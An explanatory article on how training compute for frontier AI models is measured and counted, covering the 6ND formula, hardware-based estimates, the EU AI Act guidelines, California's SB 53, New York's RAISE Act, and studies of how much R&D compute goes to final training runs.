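# What counts as training compute for a frontier AI model

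## What does a training compute figure measure?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making an AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running vast amounts of text through the model and correcting its errors. Researchers count the multiplications and additions this takes, and use the count to forecast how capable a model will be and to track the industry's growth. Legislators use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

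Adding up a model's training compute is easy once someone has decided what to include, but two people can include different things, get totals that differ tenfold or more, and both be right. For example, DistilBERT is a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one, Google's BERT. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, reported in a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind that training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. If BERT's training took 100 units, someone who counts only DistilBERT's own training reports 3 units. Someone who also counts BERT's training, because DistilBERT couldn't exist without it, reports 103 units, about 34 times as much.

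A current case is less extreme but has the same cause. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. As backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then clarified on Twitter that the figure included post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Without that clarification, a reader could have assumed that post-training was either included or left out. A total that includes post-training still may or may not count the models that wrote some of the training data, the experiments that came first, and other work.

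### Operations, speeds, chip-hours and dollars

A training compute figure counts floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition together as one fused step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills in its database, counts that step as two FLOP, as manufacturers do when they rate their chips. It does not adjust for precision, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, also recommends not adjusting for precision, because models trained with equal FLOP in the two formats perform almost equally well.

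FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. It is easy to confuse with FLOP, the number of operations, since many authors write "FLOPs" for the quantity and "FLOPS" for the speed. The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives the example of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s, which can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in one hour. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is a quantity despite its name. It equals the number of operations performed in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

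Chip-hours are a poor substitute for FLOP because chips differ. Nvidia's older V100 is rated at 125 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so an hour on an H100 equals about eight hours on a V100. Dollars are a worse substitute because prices vary between buyers and years, and the published sums cover whole companies, so they can't be used to work out the FLOP of a single model. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, of which most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

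### Counting the operations

For language models nearly everyone starts from one formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, or weights) and D is the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words that the model processes in training). The derivation comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), whose two lead authors also appear in the Anthropic disclosure.

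In the forward pass, the model processes a token and predicts the next one. The chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters uses 2N operations per token.

The backward pass then calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It runs through the layers in reverse. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, which gives the correction to make. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to calculate the correction for the preceding layer. Each of these two calculations is about as large as the forward pass, so together they take 4N operations. Adding the forward pass gives 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

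The backward pass typically takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, but Epoch AI found that the ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer can skip the calculation for its inputs because no layer precedes it. Applying the correction to the weights adds operations, but this happens once per batch of examples, so it matters only when batches are small. Deep networks trained with large batches, which are now the norm, have a ratio close to 2:1. Epoch AI also counted the operations with profiling software, and after fixing the software's counting errors, the measured ratio was very probably 2:1 as well. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train the rest. Each frozen parameter takes about four operations per token, because no correction is calculated for it.

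The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to the others in the text. In the derivation by Kaplan and colleagues, this omitted computation increases the forward pass's compute by a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. With a width of 16,000, the increase is about 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 68% for texts of 131,000 tokens, where the short formula is no longer accurate enough. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) notes that attention makes up a larger share of compute in small models because they are narrower.

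Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example, because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation, allowing for attention and a small share of very long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25. The short formula is about 6% low, which is trivial compared with a factor of 34.

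D is the number of tokens processed, so text used twice in training counts twice. The original derivation excludes the embedding table from N. This table turns each token into a list of numbers by looking up a row, which takes almost no arithmetic.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. Such a model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the rest add no computation for that token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct count is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fifteen times too high and, unlike either total for DistilBERT, simply wrong.

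### Estimating from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that is achieved on useful work. It falls well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, and for earlier steps in calculations that have to run in order. Epoch AI takes 30 to 50% as typical of large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60%. Both methods go back at least to a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* follows the approach in that analysis.

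Epoch AI's own worked example is iGPT-L, a version of ImageGPT, the image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days and did not give the number format or the utilisation. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, and with 86,400 seconds in a day:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22, so swapping one plausible guess for another changes the total by two thirds. The number format can matter more, because a chip's peak speed roughly doubles each time the precision halves. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100, the missing details about precision make the estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

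The hardware formula can also be used in reverse to check a compute figure. At peak speed, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 10.7 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, it would take 27 million, or about 68 days on the 16,384 chips that Meta used. That is consistent with the two to four months that large training runs usually last.

The two methods normally agree within a factor of two, and the choice between them depends on the available information and the purpose. Epoch AI favours the operation count when it has the details, since an outsider usually has to guess the utilisation needed for a hardware estimate. For regulators, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware estimate, because chips and running time are less sensitive than a model's design and a cloud provider can help confirm them. However, hardware records do not separate one technique from another.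 If a rule counts reinforcement learning but excludes data generation, and both ran on the same cluster, total chip-hours do not show how much compute each used.

The uncertainty is much larger when a developer publishes almost nothing. Epoch AI had to estimate GPT-4's training compute from second-hand reports about hardware and duration, and it considers such speculative estimates accurate to within a factor of about 31 in either direction. Disclosing the missing facts would resolve this uncertainty, but it would not by itself settle whether DistilBERT's total should include the compute used to train BERT.

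### How a frontier model comes into being

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, by Epoch AI's reckoning, and 6ND applied to that one stage gave nearly the whole answer. The work behind a leading model in 2026 is more varied. Developers differ in the order and repeat some stages, but the usual sequence runs roughly like this:

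1. In experiments, researchers train many smaller models to compare designs, data and settings, so the compute goes into models that mostly never reach a user.
2. In data generation and filtering, existing models write or rewrite training text and score documents for quality, and the compute goes into running those models.
3. In pretraining, the new model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, and the compute goes into forward and backward passes.
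4. In mid-training, developers continue in the same way on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture, often heavy in mathematics, code and long documents, so the compute again goes into forward and backward passes.
5. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, which uses the same two passes on far fewer tokens.
6. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely; the compute goes into generating the attempts as well as learning from them, so 6ND covers only part of it.
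7. In distillation, a large model acts as teacher and a smaller student learns to imitate its outputs, with compute going into running the teacher and training the student.

Developers run so many experiments because the large training run is expensive. An Anthropic researcher told Air Street Press, in *Turning compute into intelligence*, that the experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can take very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about 1% of pretraining.

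### Four groups of work

When deciding what to count, sorting operations by what they contributed to the finished model is more useful than sorting them by stage, because a single stage can include quite different kinds of work.

| Group | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Operations that change the released model's own weights | Pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, the learning step of reinforcement learning |
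| Update inputs | Operations that produce the material for those updates | Attempts at tasks, generated text, grades, a teacher's outputs, data filtering |
| Embodied compute | The training of other models that helped to make this one | Teachers, graders, models that write data, an earlier model whose weights served as the starting point |
| Developer knowledge | Operations that left nothing behind except what the developers learned | Small-scale experiments, abandoned designs |

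One step in training Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, involves three of the groups. To teach the model which answers people prefer, the institute collected answers to a set of prompts from a pool of other models and from Tülu itself. Another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, graded them. A frozen copy of Tülu calculated the probability of each selected answer, and training then adjusted the live copy by comparison with those probabilities. These adjustments are weight updates. The answers, grades and probabilities are update inputs, and the original training of the grader and of the models in the pool is embodied compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that the live and frozen copies used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model that the institute started from. Training a grader like GPT-4o would also take far more compute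 than this step, even though the grader only marked answers.

Generating the data a model learns from can take far more compute than updating its weights. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned entirely from games against itself, and it searched through possible continuations before every move. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and learning from the move took about 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

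Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They include AlphaGo Zero's search because the program's games reflected how well it played at that moment and would have been much less useful to another program. They exclude the generation of text that any developer could reuse. Their total therefore covers only some of the compute used to create update inputs, and it excludes discarded experiments altogether.

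Other purposes require different boundaries. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. They classify the activities of a whole company, whereas Erben and colleagues classify the work behind one model. They would rather count something harmless than miss something that speeds up progress.

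Some work doesn't fit neatly into any of the groups. If a cluster crashes and the developer restarts from weights saved an hour earlier, the lost hour of training updated the weights, but the restart erased those updates, and nobody learned much from them. Training an earlier model whose weights became the starting point for a new one is also hard to classify. The table counts it as embodied compute because it was first part of another model's training, but unlike the training of a teacher or grader, it shaped the weights the new model still carries.

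## What do existing rules count?

The European and American laws that single out models by their training compute set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25, is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Whether a model closer to a threshold exceeds it can depend on which operations count. The laws address this in a sentence or less, and most of the detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025.

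### The EU's AI Act

Under Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, is presumed to pose "systemic risk" when the cumulative amount of computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models in this class have heavier duties. They have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the class.

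Article 51 of the EU AI Act doesn't define "cumulative", but Recital 111 explains what it covers. The total includes the compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals are paragraphs in a law's preamble that guide courts in interpreting the law but impose no duties of their own.

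This definition depends on why a developer used the compute, whether or not it changed the model's weights. The recital lists synthetic data generation, for example, even though it changes no weights in the new model. Read literally, the wording would also cover experiments and the training of teacher and grader models, because developers do both to make a model more capable and "such as" shows that the three examples aren't a complete list.

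Neither the wording nor the number has changed since. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the Act from 27 July 2026, but it changed nothing between Articles 50 and 56, where the threshold is set. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December 2026.

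### The Commission's guidelines

The rules on counting are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them (European Commission, *General FAQ*), so a developer who counts differently may have to defend that choice in court. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, when the rules on models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

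The annex defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount of compute used. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and fine-tuning, and another 3 × 10^24 to have an existing model write private training text. The developer must use the cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 for the test, which puts the model above the 10^25 threshold. The narrow definition would count only the 8 × 10^24 and leave the model below it.

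The narrow definition matters mainly at a much lower threshold. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, with exceptions above and below that figure. It chose the threshold by estimating the compute used to train eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to the comparison in the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because several of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. A frontier model exceeds the threshold under any definition of training compute, and Llama 3.1 405B does so by a factor of about 400.

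#### What the cumulative total includes

For the cumulative total, the European Commission's general rule is that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This differs slightly from the recital, which is based on what the developer intended. For example, a developer may run an experiment to improve the model, but the experiment may fail and contribute nothing.

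Under the general rule, everything that directly updates the weights counts. So does generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away. If a developer merges existing weights into the model or uses them as its starting point, the training of those weights counts too.

The Commission then lists examples of compute that providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data;
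- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that improves the model only through what people learned from it, such as exploratory research, or failed experiments in data generation;
- training the parent model in distillation, that is, the teacher;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score outputs, and value functions, which predict how well an unfinished attempt will score;
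- recomputing activations to save memory.

Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass also needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would add 2N operations per token to the usual 6N, so the chips would do a third more work to produce the same model. This repeated work doesn't count towards training compute, so a developer who estimates compute from hardware will get too high a total if the utilisation figure includes it.

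Excluding diagnostic work and recomputation fits the general rule, since neither makes the model more capable. The other exclusions are exceptions to it. Research that leads to a more efficient training technique contributes to the model's capabilities, and so does training a good teacher or reward model. The Commission gives a practical reason for the exclusion for public data, but none for those for teachers and auxiliary models. It also warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

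The exclusions for teachers and auxiliary models cover training them but not running them. If a teacher produces text for a student and the developer keeps that text private, the teacher's forward passes appear to count as data generation. The guidelines don't mention the compute for running a reward model, but the general rule seems to include it because the reward model's scores help make the main model more capable.

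A teacher's training is excluded "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A teacher and its student can count as the same model because the European Commission defines a model broadly. Under its definition, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and whatever the same provider later develops from that run is still the same model. The Commission gives distillation as one example of why models are hard to separate. A company that distils its own large model into a small one may therefore still have a single model under this definition. The small version could then fall under the heavier duties even if its own training took far less than 10^25 FLOP.

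Reinforcement learning doesn't appear in the annex, although by 2025 it was a standard part of making a leading model. The learning step updates the weights, so it counts under both definitions. Generating the attempts that the model learns from contributes to capabilities, so it should count toward the cumulative total. It is less clear whether generating them contributes "directly" to parameter updates, as the narrow definition requires.

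#### Estimating and reporting the total

Providers can use either the operation count or the hardware estimate, and they count every operation equally whatever its precision. The European Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the real total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 and the report would still be acceptable. A model reported at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP could therefore be above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission doesn't explain in the annex how it would treat such a case, though it expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

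The margin allows for honest uncertainty about the amount of work, but it doesn't allow a developer to leave out a category. In the earlier example, private data generation made up 3 × 10^24 of the 1.1 × 10^25 total, or about 27%. A developer who omitted it would report 8 × 10^24, and the true figure would be 37.5% higher.

For large models without separate experts, the annex recommends the formula 6ND. Under a footnote, a model is large enough if its number of *parameters* is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. This looks like a slip, because the derivation by Kaplan and colleagues, which the annex cites, compares a twelfth of the context with the model's *width*. One twelfth of a 131,000-token context is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The footnote would therefore allow the formula for a model of width 16,000, even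 though attention over a context that long adds about 68% to the 6ND figure, far outside the 30% margin. Few developers train mainly on such long texts, so the error probably does little harm in practice.

Timing also affects the count. Developers allocate compute well before a large run starts, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. Those who expect to stay below it must keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. This is hard to reconcile with the recital, which covers work "prior to deployment". If a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then spends 2 × 10^24 on further reinforcement learning, the total under the guidelines would seem to be 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could argue from the recital that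 the later work doesn't count, or at least that it belongs to a new deployment.

A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with evidence such as benchmark scores, so the size of the total can still matter for a model that is clearly over the threshold.

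### California and New York

The American threshold of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It didn't list which kinds of work counted toward the total. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators kept the number and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes a small gap, since some chips can also do low-precision arithmetic on whole numbers.

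Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, so it can't wait until the run finishes to work out the total.

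SB 53 is more explicit than the EU's guidelines about compute used after pretraining. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises the total as covering the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Compute for reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating the attempts as well as learning from them, although the definition doesn't specify this. The definition also doesn't mention data generation, teacher models or experiments, and a developer could reasonably argue that none of these modifies the model.

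Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models used the same number as California's threshold. It included post-training, so it covers the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the law names. If the law also required developers to count private data generation, the disclosure wouldn't show whether those models were above or below the threshold. California has no counterpart to the Commission's annex that would settle whether developers must count it, and SB 53 sets no margin of error.

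*California SB 53* (2025) recognises that a compute threshold would miss some dangerous models. Its opening findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year.

New York's RAISE Act isn't yet in force. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The changes take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the new definition of a frontier model follows California's approach, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

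In the original version, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, so the law's reach would have depended on the price of compute. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A developer paying less than roughly $1.40 per chip-hour would have spent under $100 million on that much compute, and the law would not have covered the model.

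The other feature was a separate route for distilled models. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the law also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The legislators covered the student because of where it came from and didn't add the teacher's compute to its total, so nobody had to decide how much of the teacher's training to count.

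The amendment removed both the cost threshold and the distillation route. A student model whose own training took 10^25 FLOP and cost $8 million would have been a frontier model under the original text, but it isn't one under the new text unless its teacher's training counts towards its total compute. The new definition doesn't mention teachers. Since New York dropped an explicit rule on distillation, it would be hard to argue that the remaining text includes one.

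New York and California now both place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York previously based this on how much a developer spent on compute. A small company can therefore train a model above 10^26 operations and still avoid some duties. A large company isn't a frontier developer if all its models stay below that threshold.

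### Proposed standards

Researchers and companies have proposed more detailed rules, none of which has legal force. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published principles for measuring training compute in 2024. The principles exclude some of the computation used to develop a model from its total.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier objected to the Forum's exclusions. They start by counting everything a developer expended on the model. They worry that ambiguous accounting creates loopholes. If a rule counts fine-tuning but ignores data generation, for instance, a developer near a threshold can shift compute from training to preparing better data and report a smaller total for an equally capable model.

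Casper and his co-authors also recognise that an accounting standard shouldn't discourage developers from reducing risks. Counting everything could do that, because a developer would have a reason to do less safety testing if it could push a model over a threshold. The Commission avoids this problem by excluding evaluations and red-teaming. Counting everything also requires records of work that may have served several models, and someone has to decide how to divide that work among them.

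In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues use a narrower test. Apart from weight updates, they count only the creation of inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Commission drew on experts from the same centre, but its guidelines treat data generation differently. If a developer has an existing model write mathematics exercises and keeps them private, the guidelines count the compute used to write them. Erben and colleagues would exclude it because another model could learn from the same exercises. The Commission could hardly have excluded it, since the recital names synthetic data generation as part of the total.

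The table compares the official rules with the test by Erben and colleagues. An unbracketed "yes" or "no" means that the rule or study addresses the item. Brackets mean that the answer follows only from its general principle. California and New York share a column because New York's new definition follows California's. Casper and colleagues would answer yes to every row by default.

| Item | EU, cumulative total | EU, ordinary models | California and New York | Erben and colleagues |
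|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | No, if people only learned from them | (No) | Not mentioned | No |
| Failed runs | Not mentioned, apart from failed data-generation experiments, which don't count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | (No) |
| Reinforcement learning | (Yes) | (Learning step yes; attempts unclear) | Yes | Yes, including attempts |
| Teacher training | No | (No) | Not mentioned; New York dropped its separate rule | (No) |
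| Data generation | Yes, unless the data is public | (No) | Not mentioned | Only if the data depends on the model's current state |
| Auxiliary models | Training no; (running yes) | (No) | Not mentioned | (Training no; grading the model's current attempts yes) |
| Earlier checkpoints | Yes, if their weights went into the model | Not mentioned | Yes, if the model is a modified version | (Unclear) |
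| Recomputation | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | (Unclear) |

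## Do experiments and ablations belong to a model's total?

The European Commission leaves experiments out of a model's total if they contributed only knowledge. This can exclude most of the compute a developer uses for research and development. At OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, the final training runs of released models accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of spending on that compute. The rest went to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research.

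### What developers run before a final run

Developers use smaller models to try to settle the design of a final run. In a scaling test, they train a series of models of increasing size, plot how prediction error falls as compute grows, and extend the curve to the scale they plan for the final run. To compare two designs, they can run the series for both and see which curve is lower at that scale.

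An ablation removes or changes one part of the training setup and keeps the rest the same. For example, to test whether computer code in the training data improves a model's mathematics, a developer trains one small model with the code and another without it, then compares their scores. Each question needs at least two runs, and often more, because a difference between two runs can be due to chance.

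Before committing a whole cluster, developers also do trial runs closer to full scale, often called derisking runs, to catch problems that small models don't have. They also finish training some models but never release them, because the models disappointed or a better one was ready.

A single experiment uses little compute compared with the final training run. By the formula 6ND, a model with a tenth of the final model's parameters and a tenth of its training tokens takes a hundredth of the compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be a model of about 40 billion parameters trained on 1.56 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. But a hundred such runs use as much compute as the final one, and a large company has hundreds of researchers with ideas to test.

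### Final runs as a share of R&D spending

The first estimate of the overall proportion was for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of OpenAI's investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute after spreading its cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so that OpenAI had incurred $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two and got $5 billion of R&D compute. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

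Epoch AI estimated the cost of renting the chips for the final run of each model released between April 2024 and March 2025. The largest run was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives $130 million and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. The final runs together came to roughly $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending, and the other 90.4% includes derisking runs.

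One company's spending in one year might have been unusual, but data are also available for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for both in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

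To calculate these shares, Denain and Wu had to match each year of spending to the models it paid for. Developers pay for a model's compute months before its release, so they assumed a lag of one quarter. They matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 releases, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the base model's training only once.

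The next step was to turn each model's FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nobody outside the companies knows the utilisation or the price, so Denain and Wu ran a simulation that calculated the companies' costs 50,000 times, drawing both values at random each time. Most draws were between 15 and 35% for the utilisation of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and between $1.50 and $3 for the price. Where a model's FLOP was also uncertain, the simulation drew that too. Within each draw, every model got the same utilisation and price, because separate draws would have let errors cancel out and made the final range too narrow. If the true price was $3, for example, it was probably near $3 for all the models.

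The ranges are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). That is too low an estimate for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3% may be somewhat too high, because the R&D spending it disclosed covers fees to outside compute providers but not its own hardware.

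The article also gives two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, and doesn't specify which one produced the published shares. The geometric means of these ranges are about 10% and 3%, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's range. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of Z.ai's final-run costs under the main text's range, switching to the appendix's range would raise Z.ai's share from 12.3% to about 15%. That wouldn't change the overall finding, but the choice of range would matter more for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

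### From dollars to operations

Final training runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips do less useful arithmetic per dollar in research. Research chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs fail, and while people look for bugs. Nobody has published the real utilisation ratio, but if the rest of OpenAI's R&D achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for about 17.5% of the operations, compared with 9.6% of the money.

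Earlier estimates of the compute used to develop a model were much lower. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used available evidence on GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure. They concluded that a model's total development compute, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, was probably between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. For GPT-4, they estimated about $40 million for the final run and $90 million in hardware costs for all of development.

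The best check would be a developer's measurements of its own work from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models' data and code, came close when it studied its environmental impact. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison, Na and colleagues tracked the institute's work on a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Development added about 50% to the impact of the final training runs. The study measured energy use and its consequences, which follow chip use more closely than FLOP.

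| Estimate | What the total covers | Unit | Final runs as a share | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Development of one model, GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra | Compute | 25 to 83% | 1.2 to 4 |
| Morrison and colleagues | Development of one series of small models | Environmental impact | About 67% | About 1.5 |
| Denain and Wu, MiniMax | All R&D compute for a year | Dollars | 22.6% | 4.4 |
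| Denain and Wu, Z.ai | All R&D compute for a year | Dollars | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI | All R&D compute for a year | Dollars | 9.6% | 10.4 |

Most of the gap probably comes from what the total covers. The first two rows cover the development of particular models, while the other three include everything a company spent on R&D, whether for a released model, one due two years later or a product that failed. Research may also have grown faster than final runs since GPT-3. We can't tell from these figures how much each explanation contributes, because nobody has published both kinds of total for the same company in the same year.

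### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

Confusion between the two kinds of total helped make the figure of $5.576 million famous. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The figure is the cost of those hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each, but many people took it to be the price of building a frontier model from scratch.

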